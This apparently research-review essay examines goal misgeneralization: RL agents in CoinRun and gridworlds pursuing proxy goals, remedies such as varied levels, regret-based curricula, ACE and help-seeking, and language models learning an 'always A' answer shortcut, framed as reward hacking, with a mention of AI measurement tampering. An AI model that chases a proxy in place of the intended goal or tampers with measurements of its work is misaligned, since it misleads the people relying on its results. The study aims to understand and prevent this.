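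A comment under the forum post objects that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are. Brown and Young's experiments give this some support, because order had an effect when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that has to reach both red and blue crosses faces the same two tasks whichever comes first, so counting the weight settings that solve both would not predict that effect. However, the simpler feature is usually also the one learned faster, and no experiment on agents has yet tested a case where the two differ.

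A network may learn something about a feature even when its answers don't depend on it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a test by Harshay Shah and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Monster Gridworld. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the class. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. But when the 2026 study isolated the strongest components of what such networks had learned, it found that those components responded to the photographs.

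### What the designers meant

Training doesn't favour a feature just because the designers intended it, so in that sense an agent can keep a spurious constant feature as readily as an intended one. The yellow-line maze is the clearest case, because the designers could change their minds after training about which feature they had meant, and the agent would be the same.

Features that are equally constant in training may still have unequal chances of being kept. The feature that designers care about is often a small object in a large scene, like the coin, while walls, backgrounds and directions are present on almost every screen. Hermann and colleagues suggest that size alone may explain why image classifiers often rely on the background instead of the object in front of it. If so, many intended goals start at a disadvantage. A designer could use the same bias to help the agent learn the intended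 goal, by making the coin very large or giving it a shape that networks pick up easily, but this would help only if the coins in later levels looked the same.

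## How much variation in training removes a spurious constant?

Designers who know which constant feature is spurious can break its link with reward, for example by moving the coin away from the wall in some training levels. How well this works depends on the share of levels in which they break the link and how far they move the rewarded object in those levels.

### A few misplaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin, then tested them all on levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the smallest share they tried, made agents much better at pursuing it, and larger shares helped more. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi noted from its graph that 2% had cut the rate of goal misgeneralization to about a third.

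In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, and the agent can't have learned much from many of those. An agent that just runs right still collects nearly 60% of randomly placed coins, so running right would have failed in only about 800 of the 2,000 levels, less than 1% of the training set.

The remaining third is still a lot of failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that training with 2% "prevents goal misgeneralization", which is stronger than the original claim that it helps greatly.

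The variation may also have made the agents less able to finish levels. adamShimi pointed out that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common, and guessed that they had learned that running right was not enough but had not become competent at anything harder. The published paper measured these deaths in the training levels, where the coin was usually still at the end. If the agents also died more often in the test levels, part of the fall in goal misgeneralization came from agents that never reached the end.

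Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share. They placed the coin at random within a strip at the right-hand end of every level and trained agents with strips of different widths. A strip covering the last 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. Their page of randomly selected clips, *coinrun videos*, describes this agent as still able to dodge obstacles, so the remedy did not obviously reduce skill in their version.

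The 20% is the size of the strip at the end of the level where the coin was placed, so the coin was short of the end in most training levels, though never by much. In the 2% case, the coin could be anywhere in 2% of training levels.

The agent trained on the strip had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level. It could have earned full reward in training by running to the last 20% and only then looking for the coin, but its behaviour in the test levels shows that it had learned something more general.

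### A wider region for the cheese

Results in the maze were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the top-right region where the cheese could appear during training, from 1 (only the corner square) to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was "quite large", which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

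The difference from the CoinRun strip may come from what each agent sees. CoinRun shows only the part of the level around the character, so a coin near the start looks much like a coin near the end. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once. If it trained with the cheese at the top right, it has never seen cheese at the bottom left of the screen. The two studies also used different networks and training algorithms, and nobody has tested this explanation.

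The maze result is weaker evidence than it looks because the cheese is always in the top right part of the maze, even when the region is enlarged. Enlarging the region makes the corner square an unreliable guide to the cheese, but an agent that heads to the top right may be following a looser feature that did stay constant. To find out whether an agent can keep a feature that is no longer constant, researchers have to put the cheese anywhere in the maze in some training levels and vary the number of those levels.

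### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in 2025 with three small gridworlds modelled on the earlier games. They wrote one program to generate levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal agree, and another to generate mostly distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy earns less reward. They trained agents on mixtures with between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, and trained others on none or only on distinguishing levels.

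In all three games, the agent is a mouse in a 13×13 grid with randomly placed walls.

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is normally in the top left corner. In distinguishing levels it can be anywhere.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese normally lies on a dish, which moves from level to level. In distinguishing levels the two are in separate places, and reaching either one ends the episode.
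- *Keys and Chests* is the gridworld described earlier, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and the reverse in distinguishing ones.

Ordinary training, which the paper calls domain randomization, draws a new batch of levels from the same fixed mix for each round of PPO. With this method, agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. These thresholds are approximate, and the researchers tested no share between 10% and 100%.

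To check whether the low scores came from agents that had stopped working, the researchers also measured performance on ordinary levels and success at the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. Agents trained on mixed levels did well on ordinary ones, and where they scored badly on the intended goal, they scored well on the proxy. In the corner maze, for example, the mouse that missed the cheese was still good at reaching the corner.

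The habit faded gradually. For one agent from each setting of the corner maze, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of these positions, but some had blind spots that a designer could have missed by testing only a few positions.

Replacing the ordinary levels altogether also caused problems. Keys-and-chests agents trained only on levels with surplus keys did worse in levels where keys were scarce, which they had not seen in training. An agent needs to train on a mixture of the two kinds of level to learn to handle both.

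### What makes a level distinguishing

The same paper gives a formal definition. As before, $R$ is the intended goal, $\tilde R$ is the proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is what policy $\pi$ earns under $R$ in level $\theta$. For some loss $C\ge 0$, the level is *C-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \not\subseteq\ \Big\{\pi:\ V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\Big\}.$$

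The left side is the set of policies that are perfect for the proxy. The right side is the set of policies whose reward on the intended goal is within $C$ of the best possible. The level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy in the first set is not in the second, so an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still get a reward on the intended goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible.

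Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 and lies far from the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has pursued the proxy perfectly and gets a reward of 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for every $C$ below 1. But the proxy goal rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a second mouse could go there and then fetch the cheese. It would pursue the proxy just as perfectly and get a much higher reward. The paper's full name for such a level is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing" because the level penalizes some ways of pursuing the proxy, but not necessarily the one that a particular agent has learned.

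Moving the cheese doesn't always make a level distinguishing. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets a reward of 0 and the level provides no training signal. This happened in about 7% of the levels that the corner maze's second generator produced, so the true share of distinguishing levels was slightly lower than the nominal share.

### How a pure proxy policy can pass

Training never finds an exactly perfect policy. Theorem 1 in the paper describes what can happen when it finds one that is nearly perfect.

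Let $\alpha$ be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in testing. None of the remaining levels are distinguishing. The total reward in a level is scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy is perfect for the proxy goal in the test levels but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible reward for the intended goal.

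The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because no level pays more than that. Its average loss in training is therefore

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ (1-\alpha)\times 0+\alpha\times 1\ =\ \alpha\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, and the best policy earns 1 in every level. In 20 of them, or 2%, the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 in 980 levels and 0 in the other 20, for an average of 0.98. If training stops once a policy's average return is within 5% of the best, the threshold is 0.95, so this mouse passes. It would earn 0 in a test where the cheese is always away from the corner.

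The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely, because it makes no assumptions about which of the acceptable policies a network tends to learn. In the example, the corner-seeking mouse is acceptable, but so is a mouse that always fetches the cheese, and so is one that fetches it everywhere except in 50 arbitrary mazes, where it stands still.

Training can correct a proxy even when relying on it lowers performance only slightly, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels changed the agents' behaviour a great deal, although ignoring those coins would have lowered their success rate very little. Armstrong and colleagues' coin-seeking agent beat the standard agent by about 12.6 percentage points on random coins. If only 2% of levels have random coins, that advantage raises the overall success rate by about 0.25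 percentage points. Even a flawless player would gain only about 0.8 points.

A larger share of distinguishing levels can rule out the pure proxy policy. The policy in the proof loses more than $C$ in each of these levels, so its average loss in training is more than $\alpha C$. If $C$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the policy can no longer pass once $\alpha$ reaches 10%. However, a policy that pursues the proxy in only some of these levels might still pass.

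None of this predicts the thresholds in the experiments, because nobody chose a value of $\varepsilon$. Training stopped after a fixed number of steps, and each agent's remaining distance from the best possible policy depended on the game, the network and the settings.

### Why CoinRun needed so little

The number of informative timesteps may matter more than the share. The table shows the share multiplied by the length of training, which is roughly that number if episodes last about equally long.

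| Game | Share of varied levels | Training steps | Steps in varied levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% (large improvement) | 200 million | 4 million |
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | 200 million | 20 million |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | 200 million | 2 million |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | 400 million | 40 million |

Within a single game, the number of steps spent in distinguishing levels does seem to matter. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training to as many as 1,500 million steps. With a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after more than 200 million steps. By the end, they had spent about 1.5 million steps in those levels, close to the 2 million in the table. At smaller shares, the extra training helped progressively less. This result fits the theorem, because longer training should bring a policy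 closer to the best possible one and so reduce $\varepsilon$.

The count varies by a factor of 20 between games, so other factors must matter too. Part of the gap with CoinRun comes from how the studies report their results. The CoinRun figure is the smallest share the researchers tried, and about a third of the failures remained. The gridworld figures are the approximate shares at which agents stopped misgeneralizing. Requiring fewer remaining failures would raise CoinRun's figure, while tests below 2% might show that even fewer random coins have some effect.

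How easily the network can pick up the proxy also matters. The gridworld agents receive a stack of grids instead of an image, with each grid marking where one kind of thing is. In the dish maze, the researchers deliberately gave the network six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese. When they cut the dish to a single grid, ordinary training became fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding grids made failure much more likely, even with the same levels, reward and share of distinguishing levels, so the amount of variation needed depended on how prominent the spurious feature was.

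adamShimi made a related suggestion about CoinRun and the maze: the simpler the proxy is compared with the intended goal, the more counterexamples training may need. But as he noticed, CoinRun is an awkward case for this idea. "Move right" is a much simpler rule than "find the coin", yet a few random coins were enough to weaken it.

Chance discoveries might explain why. An agent has to touch a misplaced coin to learn that it is valuable. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right still touches more than half of the randomly placed coins, so it often receives reward in the middle of a level, with no wall nearby. A mouse heading for the corner of a maze probably comes across stray cheese less often, so it can keep missing the reward without learning that the cheese is valuable.

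The training settings differed too. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network's weights, was 0.0005 in Langosco and colleagues' experiments and 0.00005 in the gridworld study. In the two cheese games, the gridworld study also used a bonus for varied behaviour that was a tenth the size, and an agent that varies its behaviour less makes fewer accidental discoveries. These settings, rather than the games, could account for some of the difference. No experiment has trained agents on both kinds of game with matching settings, so the thresholds are best treated as specific to each set-up.

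### Kept after it stopped being constant

In the corner maze, ordinary training still produced corner-seeking agents when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. Each agent saw at least 15,000 mazes with the cheese placed at random, so the corner was no longer strictly a constant feature, and the agents had plenty of evidence that the goal was the cheese. They kept going to the corner because it led them to the cheese often enough.

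Similarly, the agents in Monster Gridworld that trained on short episodes kept collecting shields, although they had occasionally seen a grid without monsters. So an agent can keep a feature even if it isn't strictly constant in training. Whether it does depends more on how much reward it loses by following the feature, averaged over all of training, and on how strongly the network is biased towards the feature to begin with.

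Agents can therefore pursue a feature that was not quite constant in training, so the claim that they pursue "whatever never changed" is too narrow. A designer who finds a few hundred counterexamples to a proxy in a training set can't conclude that the agent will have learned to ignore the proxy.

Varying the right feature in a small share of training levels often worked. The share was two percent in CoinRun and one percent in the dish maze, and training methods that seek out levels where the agent does badly can work with less. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues see the main difficulty with relying on diverse training data as the need to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment. They point out that people often fail to do this even in image classification, a comparatively simple task.

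## Can training find the revealing situations that its designers missed?

An agent that runs past a misplaced coin scores lower than a skilled player would. A training program can detect that shortfall without any information about coins or walls, then give the agent more levels like that one. In principle, the designers don't have to know which feature is spurious.

The shortfall is called regret. With the notation of the previous section, the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

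$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

the best reward any policy could earn there minus what this policy earns. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is far away, the mouse earns 0 where the best policy earns nearly 1, so its regret is nearly 1.

Regret-based training adds a second program, called the adversary, which decides what the agent trains on:

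1. The policy plays some levels, and the adversary estimates its regret in each.
2. The adversary keeps the levels with the highest regret.
3. PPO trains the policy on those levels.
4. As the policy improves, its regret in those levels falls, and other levels take their place.

A policy that follows a proxy therefore trains increasingly on levels that penalize the proxy. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, it gets more mazes with cheese there until it learns to fetch it.

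Picking the levels with the lowest scores works badly. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, the adversary quickly collected mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, these made up about 80% of its collection, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels it was drawing from. Such mazes provide no training signal, so the agents did poorly even in ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 in an unsolvable maze.

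### What low regret guarantees

Let $\Lambda$ be a mix of levels, meaning a probability for each level, and let $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret over that mix. The aim of minimax regret training is to find the policy whose regret is smallest when the adversary chooses the worst mix for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its average reward in the test levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

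A policy that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the test mix.

This result doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the earlier example of 1,000 mazes, the corner-seeking mouse passed ordinary training with an average of 0.98 because only 20 mazes had their cheese elsewhere. An adversary would pick only those 20, where the mouse's regret is 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would rule out the corner-seeking policy. The paper also proves the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every possible mix must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

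However, training may not find the policy that the theorem describes, and the theorem depends on several assumptions. The designers don't have to know the proxy goal or recognize a level that distinguishes it from the intended goal, but the adversary has to be able to generate such levels for training. If the test contains a kind of level that the adversary can't generate, the proof fails because it treats the test as one of the adversary's possible choices.

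The reward must also be correct in those levels. CoinRun meets this condition because the game rewards touching the coin wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. An adversary would then push the agent towards whatever the faulty reward favours.

If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a mix whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$. A large $\eta$ makes the guarantee nearly worthless, and $\eta$ can be large when regret is hard to estimate.

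The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun. If the path forks and the coin is off the screen on one branch, no policy can always choose correctly, so some regret is unavoidable. If the worst levels have an unavoidable regret of 0.3 and the test levels have none, the theorem allows a policy to fall $0.3+\varepsilon$ short on the test levels, because improving on them wouldn't lower its worst-case regret. The paper suggests that a refined version of the objective could fix this.

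### Replaying and editing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods in the three gridworlds where they had tested ordinary training.

Prioritized level replay stores up to 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the designers' generator and estimates the policy's regret on each one without training on it. In other rounds, it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret.

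ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, it made 12 small random changes to each copy. In the corner maze, these changes added or removed walls or moved the mouse's starting square, but never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many similar copies of a distinguishing maze, where the cheese is away from the corner, but could not create one by altering a maze with the cheese in the corner.

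Each method needs an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. The other uses the highest possible reward instead, calculated exactly. In the two cheese games, this requires only finding the shortest path, but in keys and chests the program must compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting things for each level. Designers of more complicated environments usually can't do this calculation, so the exact version shows what better estimates could achieve.

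In the corner maze with 1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner, while both methods produced agents that went to the cheese, whichever estimate they used. Some combinations of method and estimate still worked with smaller shares of distinguishing levels. As the theory predicts, distinguishing levels made up a much larger share of the levels the adversary selected than of the levels it drew from.

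ACCEL with exact regret was the most successful combination, largely preventing misgeneralization in all three games even when only 0.001% of the generator's levels were distinguishing. At that share, training in the corner maze would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels from the generator, assuming 256 new levels per round. Editing never moved the cheese, so all the copies of those levels shared a handful of cheese positions. Replay with the practical estimate was the least robust combination, and in the corner maze some agents still had blind spots where they missed the cheese.

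Every agent in a given game trained on the same number of timesteps, but the regret-based methods also played extra levels to estimate regret, so a run in the cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of the 40 for ordinary training. The extra time doesn't explain their advantage, because in the dish maze, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did worse at the smallest shares than most regret-based runs did within 200 million.

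A prominent proxy also hampered the regret-based methods less. The extra grids for the dish, which had hampered ordinary training, had little effect on regret-based training. The grids may make the dish easier for the policy to learn, but the adversary can still detect the low score of a policy that pursues the dish.

The adversary can't penalize a proxy until the policy has begun to follow it, which may be a weakness. Brown and Young found that attractions from a first stage of training persisted through a second, so a late correction might leave traces of the proxy. However, their second stage didn't penalize the old attraction, whereas a regret-based curriculum repeatedly penalizes the proxy. Varying when the distinguishing levels first appear would test whether the order of training matters here too.

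### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate of regret. It succeeded with exact regret, so the problem was the estimate.

The practical estimate can detect a missed opportunity only if the agent has taken it at least once. In the corner maze, a mouse may stumble on the cheese. If it does, its best score is far above its average, and the adversary keeps the level. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, a high score requires several successes in a row, and the chests are hard to find by chance.

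Here is an invented example with discounting left out:

| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible reward | 3 | 3 |
| Best reward the agent has earned | 3 | 1 |
| Its current average | 2.5 | 1 |
| Exact regret | 0.5 | 2 |
| Estimated regret | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent has the most to learn from the level with surplus keys, but the regret estimate ranks that level last. ACCEL compounds the error by copying the levels that the estimate ranks too high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why the estimate hurt ACCEL more than it hurt replay in this game, although ACCEL did better when regret was exact.

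The same difficulty affects regret-based training in general. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. It instead selects levels by *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Learnability may work better for teaching skills than for correcting goals. If an agent always runs past the coin in a certain level, it never solves that level, so the level would have low learnability even though its regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learnability as an alternative that researchers had not yet studied for goal misgeneralization.

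Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the target and try to estimate it better. They find that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Their new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed the existing ones. They also give the program that generates levels more frequent feedback, so it can learn which of its choices made a level difficult. They aim to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, so it is not yet clear whether the new estimate would find the levels with surplus keys.

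### When no level reveals the proxy

Replay can repeat a rare distinguishing level thousands of times, but only if the generator produces one. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret in every level the adversary can choose.

Editing can create the missing levels, but only if the edits change the right feature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions of ACCEL. The table describes each version for the corner maze, where $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels that the generator produces.

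| Edits to each copy | Where the cheese ends up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 changes to walls or the mouse's start | Where it was | Works if the generator supplies some distinguishing levels |
| 11 such changes, then a new position for the cheese | A random square with probability $\alpha$, otherwise the corner | Less robust |
| 12 changes, each with a 1 in 12 chance of resetting the cheese in the same way | Where it was in about 35% of copies | In between |
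| 11 changes to walls or the mouse's start, then a random position for the cheese | Usually away from the corner | Works even when $\alpha=0$ |

The second version did worse than the first, even though only the second can move the cheese. When $\alpha$ is small, the second version's last edit nearly always puts the cheese back in the corner, so edited copies of a useful level are seldom useful.

The fourth version found the revealing levels without seeing any examples from the generator. The researchers had to build an editor that could move the cheese away from the corner, but they didn't have to tell the program that the corner was a proxy or in which mazes to move the cheese.

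The same applies to CoinRun, whose standard generator always places the coin at the wall. An adversary searching through its levels could find harder jumps and faster enemies, which would make the agent better at running to the right, but the adversary would never find a level where running to the right was a mistake. An automatic curriculum can vary only what its generator or editor allows, so it can't remove a spurious constant that they keep fixed.

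Some variation in the right feature may be enough, even if it doesn't cover the whole range. In another corner maze experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing levels was always within a small region around the corner, but in the test it could be anywhere. Ordinary training failed for every region size, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

With automatic curricula, designers therefore don't have to identify the spurious feature or decide how often to vary it, but they still need a broad enough space of levels and a reward that is correct throughout it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also be more capable adversaries, which could construct rare situations that people would miss. That seems plausible for levels within a given space, but a better search doesn't supply a reward for situations that the designers never considered.

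### Learning from new levels without a reward

Sometimes an agent meets levels where the coin is no longer at the wall, but nobody can provide a reward in them. Armstrong and his co-authors designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) for this case. It starts from the idea that the new levels can reveal which explanations of the old reward disagree, even if they can't reveal which one is right.

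For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues first gave ACE rewarded and unrewarded situations from ordinary training levels. Each situation consisted of the last two screen images, which show how things are moving, and a bar whose shade indicated the agent's action. An agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It moved mainly right, received no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 timesteps.

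ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. The researchers continued in two ways:

- A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates, with no human help.
- For the main ACE agent, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the intended one. The agent then trained for 100,000 timesteps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

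The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, the prudent agent in 65.42%, and the main ACE agent in 71.70%, so about half of the improvement did not require the human choice. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution that uses no new reward information. That is accurate for the prudent agent, but the person's choice between two images is information about the reward, even if only a single bit. Making that choice takes far less work than rewarding thousands of new levels.

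It is also hard to judge how good this result is. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't separate deaths and unreachable coins from cases where the agent ignored the coin. Training an agent with the true reward for the same 100,000 timesteps would show how much of this failure rate came from the reward ACE inferred.

The 2023 paper described ACE as proprietary and said little about how it forms its candidates. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method more fully. ACE learns several concepts that all fit the labelled data, then trains them to make confident but different predictions on some of the new, unlabelled inputs. The disagreement has to be selective. In CoinRun, the two candidates should disagree about a coin halfway along the level but agree that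 an empty stretch of ground earns nothing.

This version matched or outperformed earlier methods on benchmarks where a spurious feature always accompanies the correct one in the labelled data. It also did well at detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the measurements of its work look good without doing the work. These tests concern predictions, so they are stronger evidence for the way ACE separates explanations than for its use in training agents.

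ACE still depends on what the new levels contain. If the coin had been beside the wall in all 50 of them, they could not have distinguished the two candidates. ACE's advantage over a curriculum is that the levels can come from wherever the agent is being used, and nobody has to supply a reward or know in advance what has changed.

### Asking a supervisor for help

An agent could also stop when a situation looks unfamiliar and let a supervisor take over. This needs no reward in the new levels and no advance list of what might change, but the agent has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar.

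Trinh and colleagues tested this in the CoinRun experiment described earlier, in which an expert could take over from an agent that ran past coins. They tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty, all based on the probabilities it gave its actions. For each measure, they set thresholds from its typical values in ordinary levels, so that the agent would ask for help when it was, for example, less certain than in 80% of ordinary situations. The agent did better with any of the five measures than without help, even when it asked rarely, and the results did not differ significantly between measures.

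The agent usually asked for help too late, though, at the far wall instead of at the coin. A late request can still be useful in CoinRun because the expert can walk back to the coin, but it would not help in a setting where the agent's mistake could not be undone.

The researchers then tried a program that learns what ordinary observations look like and flags unusual ones. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when given the screen image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better when given the output of the agent's next-to-last layer, but only about as well as asking at random moments, and its requests had no visible connection with the coin.

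The two programs that learned on the test levels when to call the expert did far better than any of these methods, and even better than the expert playing alone, so the potential gain is large. Real designers couldn't train such programs, because they wouldn't have the test levels. A summary from the researchers' institute says asking for help "mostly" works but Trinh and colleagues still see "substantial weaknesses" in the current methods. Random requests did well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having an expert play part of the game and little from the agent's ability to recognize a problem.

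*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, reached similar conclusions after comparing 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random often beat more sophisticated rules. When the researchers let a program learn the rule directly in the test environments, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19. Such programs usually did better if they received the raw observation as well as the agent's internal state, which fits the finding that the CoinRun agent's later layers contained little about the coin.

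This study is less direct evidence about goal misgeneralization, because its version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels between training and testing instead of moving the coin. Its method for choosing a rule in advance also assumes that the agent will fail because it lacks skill. The researchers trained a weakened agent on a small number of levels and used the fully trained agent as its expert. This is a reasonable way to simulate an agent facing harder jumps, but if the fully trained agent has learned to ignore coins, its expert advice will repeat that mistake.

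Theoretical work shows when asking for help can be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly face catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, an algorithm can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this kind of guarantee to environments where some mistakes are permanent.

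In the second paper, the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, so the guarantee depends on a suitable measure of similarity. A measure based on the later layers of the CoinRun agent might not distinguish a screen with a coin from one without, in which case the agent would have no reason to ask.

Designers can also reward good requests directly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) did this with language-model agents that write software and database queries. The reward depended on each request for help, and a safeguard stopped the agents from avoiding requests altogether. After training on 120 tasks, the agents asked more necessary questions and fewer unnecessary ones. Training on database tasks also improved their requests in software tasks, and vice versa. To teach a CoinRun agent to ask about misplaced coins in this way, designers would need levels where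 asking helps. A generator that always puts the coin by the wall produces no such levels.

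## Do language models keep spurious constants in the same way?

The CoinRun agent began with random weights and learned everything from screens and rewards. A language model learns from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it begins with some information about what a multiple-choice question is and what the person asking it wants. Its designers can also state the goal in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Both advantages should help the model find the intended goal among several that fit the training data, but in experiments they have prevented goal misgeneralization in only some models.

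In 2022, Shah and colleagues produced an early example by prompting Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, without training it further. The prompt contained ten worked dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asked the user for the value of each unknown and then gave the result. Every sum had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied.

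The prompt told Gopher to give the result once it knew all the values, but Gopher still followed the examples in asking at least one question before answering. It didn't copy the number of questions, which was always two in the examples, and asked one or three when the sum called for it. Gopher's weights never changed, so this example shows how a model extends a pattern in its prompt, not how reinforcement learning changes a model.

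### When the right answer is always A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, August 2026) is the closest counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers turned school-level maths problems from the GSM8K collection into four-option questions. In one training set of 1,266 questions, the right answer was always option A, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the wall. A control set had the same questions with the options shuffled. In both sets, only right answers earned the correctness reward.

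The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and aimed for three runs of each with different random seeds. The models earned reward for choosing the right letter and for using the required format, regardless of the quality of their written reasoning.

The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in mixed positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67% right after training on shuffled positions and chose A 33% of the time. After training in which A was always right, it got 26% right, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%.

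However, the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and rarely defaulted to A. Size alone can't explain their resistance, since the Llama model with 8 billion weights showed almost none.

### Solving paid less than choosing A

Mishra and colleagues say that solving the problem and choosing A earn the same reward in training. This is true only if the model solves every problem. A model that solves 70% of them earns an average of 0.7 per question by solving and 1 by choosing A, so the shortcut had an advantage here beyond being constant.

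The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), suggests why this mattered more for some models. GRPO resembles PPO but has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Suppose that six of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The right answers then have an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong ones about −1.73. If A is always correct, all six right answers end in A and neither of the wrong ones does, so the update makes the model more likely to write A as well as to reason the way it did.

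If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly therefore gets little training signal towards A, which may be why the larger Qwen models shifted less towards A. Comparing each model's accuracy before training with its later preference for A would test this.

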